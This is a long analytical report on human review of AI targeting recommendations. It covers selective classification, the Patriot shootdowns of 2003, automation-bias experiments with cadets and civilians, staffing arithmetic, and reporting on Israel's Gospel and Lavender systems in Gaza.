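Learning to defer also takes the reviewer into account. Engineers train a second component on records of human decisions, so that the system passes on the cases where people tend to do better than the machine, which aren't always the ones where the machine is unsure. With enough data, some versions provably approach the division of labour that produces the fewest errors overall. But most versions assume the reviewer's performance never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which the share of cancers radiologists found on mammograms fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. A system trained on the first ten readings would pass too many cases to a radiologist on the hundredth.

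All three methods rely on new cases resembling old ones, and an enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. Experiments show that unfamiliar objects often fail to lower a system's confidence, so it may not abstain when it should. *VX-One* (2026) tested a cyber-security classifier on categories of attack that its developers had left out of the training data. With a fixed threshold, the classifier almost never abstained, and it labelled most of the unfamiliar attacks harmless. In five of seven tests on one dataset, its median confidence on the missing category was at least 0.999.

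Results on images are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial imagery and had them abstain on the 10% of cases where they were least confident. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as image quality fell. For the most overconfident models, abstaining then made accuracy slightly worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that selective classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" as the data changed. Its tests included cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

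Missing evidence may not lower a system's confidence much. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a Gemini model's confidence in its answers about videos changed only modestly when two thirds of the frames were removed. A drone feed that cuts out behind clouds poses a similar problem. The paper proposes setting conditions on the evidence itself, separate from the confidence score. For targeting, this could mean a hold whenever the video has gaps or the image is too old, whatever the score.

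*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible change in the data if it has to answer every case, but a method allowed to abstain sometimes can. Some of these methods compare a whole batch of new cases with the training data and refuse the batch if the two differ too much. After a front line moves or a city empties, an army could similarly hold everything the software proposes there until people have checked a sample.

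### Automating the confident cases

Letting the machine settle the cases it is sure about can work well if the data are stable and the probabilities are good. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026), a study led from MIT, tested this on fact-checking. Members of the public, who could search the web, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had adjusted its scores to match how often such statements were true.

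About 1,500 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. The researchers used the results to predict the best division of labour, then tested those predictions on about 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the score | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see the score | 74.7% |
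| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see the score | 74.9% |

People added most where the AI was unsure. In the first stage, they were right 62 percent of the time when it put the odds at 50-50. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it, but they often overruled it because they trusted their own information too much. They also tried less hard, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the odds at 50-50. This did little harm overall. The harm showed mainly when the AI was confident that a statement was false, which made people's own information about 3 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

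This result does not support automatic approval of strikes. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so the best policy let the AI declare a statement true at any score above 0.69. Nearly a third of statements with a score of 0.69 are false. With weights of 100 and 5, the threshold would be far higher, and few cases might reach it. The participants also learned the right answer after every statement, which military reviewers seldom do, and nobody was trying to deceive the AI.

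The finding on effort is more relevant to a targeting cell. If the rules require a person to approve every strike, people will also review the cases where the system is confident, and the participants spent the least time on those. When the system is confident but wrong, as in the tests on unfamiliar data, its confidence score would make the reviewer less likely to look closely.

### Thirty minutes or twenty seconds

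Whether a case handed to a person gets a real examination depends largely on staffing. Suppose a headquarters receives a thousand cases a day and a proper review takes 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of work a day, which requires 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover days off. If each review takes 20 seconds, one person can finish all thousand in under six hours.

Twenty-one reviewers would also have almost no spare capacity. They could handle 1,008 cases a day, so if 100 extra cases arrived one night, the backlog would take more than twelve days to clear. If the American army reached the thousand decisions an hour it hopes for, half-hour reviews would need 500 people on duty at once, about 25 times the size of the targeting cell in Probasco's comparison.

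Triage appeals to planners because it saves reviewers' time. If software could pick out the 100 cases a day that most need attention, three reviewers on duty around the clock could give each one half an hour. The other 900 would get 20 seconds each, which is five hours' work for one person. But if 1 percent of those 900 were wrong, nine bad targets a day would get only a 20-second review. A headquarters could estimate the number of errors by giving a random sample of the 900 the full half hour as well. Reviewing 50 a day this way would need about one more person on duty.

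A commander who can't find the staff can still propose fewer targets, at least when the targets are buildings.

### When nobody answers in time

Eventually a case will reach its deadline with no answer from a person, and the system must either fire or hold fire by default. The Patriot air-defence system has a setting for each default, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence as a US Army psychologist. The semi-automatic setting is an approval mode, which holds fire if nobody answers, and the automatic setting is a veto mode, which fires.

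The arithmetic behind Chow's rule also helps in choosing what the system should do by default when nobody answers. The loss from a wrongful attack stays at 100. If the loss from holding fire on a real target is only 1, as it might be for a workshop that will still be there tomorrow, attacking without an answer makes sense only when p, the probability that the target is real, is above 0.99. If the two losses are equal, because a missile is about to hit a barracks, the threshold drops to 0.50. So a fixed target should stay on hold, while a missile defence battery may have good reason to fire.

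Headquarters can limit how long a hold lasts by sending the unanswered case to a second officer, or by letting it expire so that staff have to propose the target again with fresh evidence. Expiry is safer than letting a queue grow, because somebody will eventually be tempted to release the held cases in bulk.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. In the first case, late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's IFF transponder, got no reply, and fired. The transponder probably didn't reply because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning.

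The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

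US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British board thought the rules were too weak to stop a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile, though it did not dispute that the crew had followed them.

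Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the official accounts of the Tornado shootdown say the Patriot crew decided to fire. If those accounts are right, a safer default would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew responded in time but made the wrong decision. A compulsory wait might have saved it, although the Patriot crew could have been killed while waiting if the target had really been a missile.

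Commanders then tried a hold, apparently to get a second look before each shot. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two batteries and a command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. If so, the second battery's report only weakly confirmed the first, because both batteries could have been picking up the same kind of interference.

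The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, but the part of the official summary reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's version better. It says that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status", that two missiles followed, and that someone had violated the procedure for obtaining that status.

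The hold failed because the order that ended it was also, in effect, an order to fire. Releasing a hold should return the case to a person, and firing should require a separate order. A targeting program could have the same fault if an officer released a batch of held targets to review them and the program treated them all as approved.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A system that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

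It also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the other probable. A battery that waited for permission every time might have let some of those missiles through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm that hold would have done.

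Putting a person at the controls is not enough either. In Hawley's experience, officials say a system is under human control even when that means little more than "a warm body" at the console. He thinks people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Between approval and attack

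A planned attack may come days after its approval. Suppose a building has a 0.1 percent chance each day of passing from military to civilian use. If the identification was certain on the first day, it is 99 percent certain after ten days and 88 percent certain after 130 days, the age of the image in the workshop example. Under the first set of costs, the case should go back to a reviewer after ten days. A score that the program calculated on the first day and never updated will still be 100 percent. An outdated record also appears to have contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

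A recheck needs a trigger that doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious. The simplest is a time limit on the approval. Others are a new entry on the no-strike list near the target, a break in tracking, new imagery of the area, or a change of weapon or strike time. A strike approved for 3 a.m. because the street would be empty should be rechecked if the aircraft is delayed until 8 a.m. The recheck also has to use new evidence, since reading the same database again would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

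If the system held strikes too often, for example for every car parked near a target, officers would soon release holds without reading them. Tying holds to changes in the facts that the approval depended on would probably help. If the colonel approved a strike on the workshop believing that the house next door was a home with four people in it, the arrival of sixty people at the house should stop the attack, but a new lorry outside the workshop need not.

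The legal duty to suspend an attack when the facts change also requires someone who can still stop it. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board wanted the officer in the F/A-18 case reprimanded for not doing so. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and may not have known they were firing at an aircraft. Central Command announced no punishment.

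The same problem occurred again on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy Super Hornet in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The two airmen watched the launch and at first thought the ship was firing at a drone. Both ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A quicker order might still have come too late for that jet, given the missile's speed. But the airmen had the best evidence of the mistake, and the order to stop had to come from the ship.

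## What do experiments show about how people review machine recommendations?

Handing a doubtful target to a person helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Researchers have tested whether people do, usually by deliberately giving them wrong or random advice and counting how often they follow it. The published rates range from 4 percent to 67 percent, partly because people behaved differently across studies and partly because the studies divided by different totals.

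### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues made the closest comparison between future officers and civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, selecting only those who had attended university and were 25 or younger to match the cadets.

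Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft, and in most rounds they then saw a recommendation. The researchers presented it as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

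The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. A second analysis in the same paper gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

### What the percentages count

The lower pair divides by every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The published totals make this fairly clear. The public played 3,510 easier rounds (702 people times five), and four of the nine kinds of round had AI advice, which makes about 1,560. The total in the paper is 1,592. (The paper describes a filter that keeps only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant, but that would have left roughly half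 as many.)

About half the advice was wrong, so the public made its 143 mistakes in about 796 rounds (18 percent) and the cadets made their 20 in about 258 (8 percent). These rates agree with the second analysis, which uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Its 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets. The higher pair of rates, 18 and 8 percent, measures how often people fall for a wrong recommendation.

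Even the higher pair of figures counts only people who changed their minds. It leaves out participants who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy before they saw the AI make the same mistake. In a real operations centre, the pilot would be in just as much danger. Practice scores give a rough idea of how often this happened. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance.

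| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switches to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice rounds | 8% | 18% |
| Correct first answers that wrong advice overturned (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Wrong recommendations that became the final answer (estimate) | 31% | 66% |

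The last two rows assume that cadets' first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice. They may have been less accurate, since the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden information. "Accepting wrong advice" can mean changing a correct answer to match the AI's, or agreeing with the AI after making the same mistake. By these crude estimates, cadets rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They agreed with a wrong AI about a third of the time, mostly because they had made the same mistake themselves.

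### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The counts make this conclusion hard to believe. The researchers report 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, but only about 258 rounds had correct advice. For all 229 cases to be rejections of correct advice, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of those rounds, on a task they had mostly got right during practice.

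The paper's definition is a more likely explanation for the 44 percent figure, because it counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI agree and moved on would therefore count as averse to the algorithm. The figure is not a rejection rate, and it gives no good reason to think that officers reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

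The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers at all. The rates are 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public in its tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, so the difference between the groups seems more reliable than any single number in the paper.

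### Does knowing about AI help?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets harder to mislead. The cadets scored higher on an index of AI background, 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But once the analysis accounted for which group a person was in, neither this index nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the West Point sample other than knowledge of AI may therefore explain the difference.

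The cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They were also volunteers (45 percent of the 529 invited) who earned a little course credit, and they took the test three years later. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They are right about the aircraft, but the delay may have changed how participants understood the word "AI", which most people associated with rather different products in 2022.

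One result suggests that the cadets used some judgement. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Paying attention to a system's test record is a good habit, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a reputation. In an operations centre, this would help only if the reputation were deserved.

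The 702 civilians came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. It covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, six friendly countries such as Japan and Britain, and China and Russia. In its best-known finding, people with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

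The hump measures reliance rather than bias, because switches were counted whether the advice was good or bad. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people, since three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. The link between practice scores and switching seems more useful. People who had failed every practice round switched on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. This is roughly how sensible people should behave, and it means that a reviewer who is bad at the task will rely on the machine most.

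### When people cannot check for themselves

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight black-and-white images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

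The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time regardless of their answers. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 percent. Participants changed their decisions on whether to kill about as often. In the cases where the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second.

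The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and in the online experiment even a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box got people to reverse their own answers 65.1 percent of the time. When the robot confirmed participants' first answer, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The Patriot operators who shot down an American jet in 2003 had also grown more confident as matching reports came in.

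Whether all of this counts as overtrust is debatable. Participants had only a faint memory of what they had seen and were about 55 percent confident in their first answers. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot really had been that much better, changing their answers would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to assume it was better without evidence, and they never learned whether any of their answers were right. An officer with a new targeting tool is in much the same position unless someone has measured its error rate on similar targets or tells the officer afterwards what the bombs hit.

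*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched filmed scenes of about 20 seconds as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. A stranger appeared, carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets chose correctly.

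Participants still made many mistakes. The study's statistical model implies that in the clearer footage of one scene, they made the right decision about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he held a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, but the study found no sign that they did. Participants may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels might be wrong. The study could also have missed a moderate effect. Even its most precise estimates are consistent with labels having moved a 50–50 decision by about ten percentage points.

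The two experiments may have produced different results because people rely on a machine more when their own evidence is worse. The Australians could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, whereas Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again. The aircraft task falls between the two in both evidence and results. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it across the three tasks, which differ in many other ways. If it is right, an operator watching a man through a good camera may resist a wrong label quite well. An analyst who gets a name and a score from a program that has searched millions of phone records has nothing to look at, and is closer to Holbrook's participants.

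### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of military personnel, found no automation bias. The Israeli law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky published it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

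In one experiment, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants got more detail about the information behind the recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) concludes from this that lawyers and ethicists have treated automation bias in targeting as a fact without testing it, though he notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

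He is right about the missing tests. But comparing responses to two sources cannot show whether people examine what they receive from either one. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80 percent of those that software proposes. The gap would count as algorithm aversion, but the reviewers would still be approving most of the software's proposals, perhaps after only a glance. To detect aversion in the stricter sense, the researchers would need scenarios with a known right answer. More detail closed the gap by making people approve more of the system's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes deserved approval.

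Even so, it is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to computers simply because they are computers. Other results fit with this evidence. West Point cadets treated AI and human advisers alike. In the nine-country survey, people followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed a half-trained AI more often than a half-trained human.

### Advice about civilian lives

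Advice may work differently when people judge proportionality, which, unlike recognising an aircraft, often has no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving every civilian would result in about six million deaths in all, and saving every soldier would result in about four million.

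After the assistant advised participants to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 percent changed their answer. The proportion was nearly the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Every cadet got advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers just from being asked the same question three times. The dilemma is also far cruder than a real proportionality judgement. Still, it is unsettling that a sentence or two could shift half of these cadets, who had worked together for three months, on how many civilians to sacrifice, and that another could shift most of them back. If the effect carries over to real targeting, whoever writes the default recommendation has some influence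 over how a headquarters weighs civilian harm, even when a person approves every strike.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies the features of a described system to measure how much each one matters. The officers said they trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, but the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour. Holbrook's participants also said they took the stakes seriously, yet most of them changed their answers in response to a robot whose advice was random.

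### What time pressure does

The aircraft experiments can't isolate the effect of time pressure, which much of the worry about machine-speed targeting assumes makes people rely more on the machine. In the nine-country survey, people switched their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a hidden feature and always came last. The time limit also seems to have applied only to the first identification, not to the decision about the advice. Holbrook's participants could deliberate as long as they liked.

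*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard study, isolated the effect of time pressure. Participants played doctors who used written rules to choose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Some had no help, some saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation before they answered, some saw both only after giving a first answer, and the rest got a mixture. Participants under time pressure had two clocks on the screen, one for the session and one for the current patient.

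In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks. With the clocks, people who saw the recommendation first over-relied on it more and answered faster than people in the other conditions. That difference did not appear without the clocks.

An earlier experiment on 159 people gave a less clear result. Participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed their behaviour when they first encountered it, but those who had worked under it kept behaving in much the same way after it was removed. Five-minute blocks are too short to support firm conclusions. If the effect is real, though, reviewers who are rushed through the first week of a war may still rush in the third, when they have time to look.

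Pressure has mixed effects on how people use AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people given extra time were less influenced by an AI's answer. They also cite an experiment in which people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Time pressure sometimes raised their reliance on the advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. When researchers used time limits and money to put pressure on people sorting genuine reviews from spam, some combinations of pressure and explanation improved their use of the AI's advice and others made it worse.

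The claim with decent support is therefore narrower than the usual one. Time pressure increases over-reliance when people see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. Unfortunately, that describes most targeting screens. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box as soon as the image appears. The cadets and Holbrook's participants all answered before they saw any advice, an arrangement that earlier research found to reduce over-reliance, so their error rates may be too low for a screen like Maven's. (The same arrangement can also make experts ignore good advice, because they have already put effort into an answer of their own.)

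Swaroop's experiments compare decisions made with and without time pressure on puzzles that anyone can solve with patience, so they don't show how many seconds a reviewer needs. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice a red cross on a roof but not to decide whether a man in a phone network belongs to an armed group.

### When the machine is usually right

In most of these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, and no army would keep a tool like that for long. People using a more accurate tool would meet fewer errors, but they may well miss a larger share of them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

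Experiments on targeting gave similar results two decades ago. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, warned about automation bias in time-critical military systems. In 2007 Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match targets to weapons in a simulated command post, using software that sometimes made mistakes. Some versions only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. When the software was more reliable, its occasional mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When it was less reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases.

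Eighteen people is a small sample, but the mechanism is easy to believe. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct has learned that checking is a waste of time. Participants in a short experiment with a bad adviser can't learn this, so their acceptance rates probably understate how often officers accept recommendations after a month with a good one.

### From a game to a targeting cell

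Soldiers in combat might do better than these participants because they know their equipment and the area and have colleagues to ask. People also often become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, and the Israeli result on strikes with heavy civilian harm is consistent with that. But soldiers might also do worse, because they are tired, their superiors may want more strikes, an enemy is trying to fool the sensors, and they seldom find out when they were wrong. Nobody knows which of these influences are stronger overall.

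Laboratory findings sometimes carry over to real operations. Naval officers testing displays in a simulator in the 1990s made much the same mistakes as the crew of the Vincennes had made at sea. But the experiments on advice have tested individuals, most of them young, making one decision at a time, so they don't show how an organisation affects those decisions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote the procedures are responsible for the resulting errors. The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown of 2003 found that the US Army had trained its crews to trust the system too much.

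The experiments also leave out what people overlook when the software raises no alert. In the aircraft experiment, participants who got no advice had no chance to reconsider, so the design could test only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission may matter more for civilians near a target, since a wrong label at least gives a reviewer something to dispute.

### How many errors survive

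Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer accepts 18 percent of the wrong ones, which was the young civilians' switching rate, 18 bad targets get through. That number rises to 80 if the reviewer accepts 80 percent, a rate we assume for someone in a great hurry and somewhat higher than any the experiments found. The table adds cruder estimates from the aircraft task and assumes that reviewers approve all 900 correct recommendations.

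| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (cadets who switched) | 8 | 0.9% |
| 18% (public who switched) | 18 | 2.0% |
| 31% (cadets, counting shared mistakes) | 31 | 3.3% |
| 66% (public, counting shared mistakes) | 66 | 6.8% |
| 80% (assumed) | 80 | 8.2% |
| 100% (no effective review) | 100 | 10.0% |

The difference between the second and fourth rows matters a good deal in practice. A reviewer who can fail only by abandoning a correct view lets just 18 errors through. But when the reviewer is looking at the same poor image as the machine, both will make many of the same mistakes, and the number may be closer to 66.

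A reviewer can also catch most errors without making the approved targets any more accurate. One who rejected 82 percent of recommendations at random would let through the same 18 bad targets, along with only 162 good ones. One in ten approved targets would still be wrong, the same share as without review. So if researchers or an army report how many recommendations reviewers rejected, but not how many of those were wrong, they haven't shown that the review works.

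Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. Swaroop and colleagues found that how much people over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session predicted how much they did in the second. If four reviewers in five accept 2.5 percent of wrong recommendations and the fifth accepts 80 percent, the average is 18 percent, but the fifth reviewer would account for nearly nine tenths of the wrong recommendations accepted.

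The volume of recommendations may matter more than any of this. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias, is more worried by how many targets software can produce. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 in a day. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer accepts 18 percent of the wrong ones, an average of 1.8 bad targets get through per 100 recommendations, and 18 per 1,000. If the extra work also wears the reviewer down to accepting 80 percent of the wrong ones, 80 get through per 1,000, so ten times as many recommendations lead to about 44 times as many mistakes.

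## What is known about human review of machine-generated targets in Gaza?

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that a system called Gospel produced 100 a day. The figures appear in a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 250. By its own count, Israel struck 15,000 targets in Gaza over the next 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. People who chose and checked those targets have since spoken to journalists, mostly anonymously, because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. The military has published its rules, but it has not let outsiders examine its systems, as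 Sylvia (2025) notes in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean.

### What Gospel and Lavender produce

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a decision-support system that suggests buildings and other physical objects. A second such system, Lavender, deals with people. The Israeli military says in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) that Gospel combines data from separate sources and directs an analyst to objects that may have a military connection. The Post's sources say hundreds of algorithms feed into it. One searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal the digging of rocket pits, and an analyst can check a suggestion of that kind by looking at the same photograph. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

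Lavender's suggestions are harder to check. Three people familiar with the system told the Post that it scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise a person's score. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

The military disputes this. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system, apparently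 Lavender or something very similar, that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Gospel suggests buildings and other objects | Official statement and testimony |
| Lavender holds linked data on suspected militants | Official statement and testimony |
| Lavender scores people by likeness to known militants | Testimony; an officer's lecture describes such a system, but the military denies using one |
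| It flagged about 37,000 people | Testimony; the military denies having a kill list |
| It learns from a few confirmed militants and a mass of unlabelled people | Outside researchers' reconstruction |

The last row comes from the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak. In a September interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they also said that much less is known about Gospel.

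### The six officers' account

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) first made the system public. The journalist Yuval Abraham wrote the article for +972 and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets.

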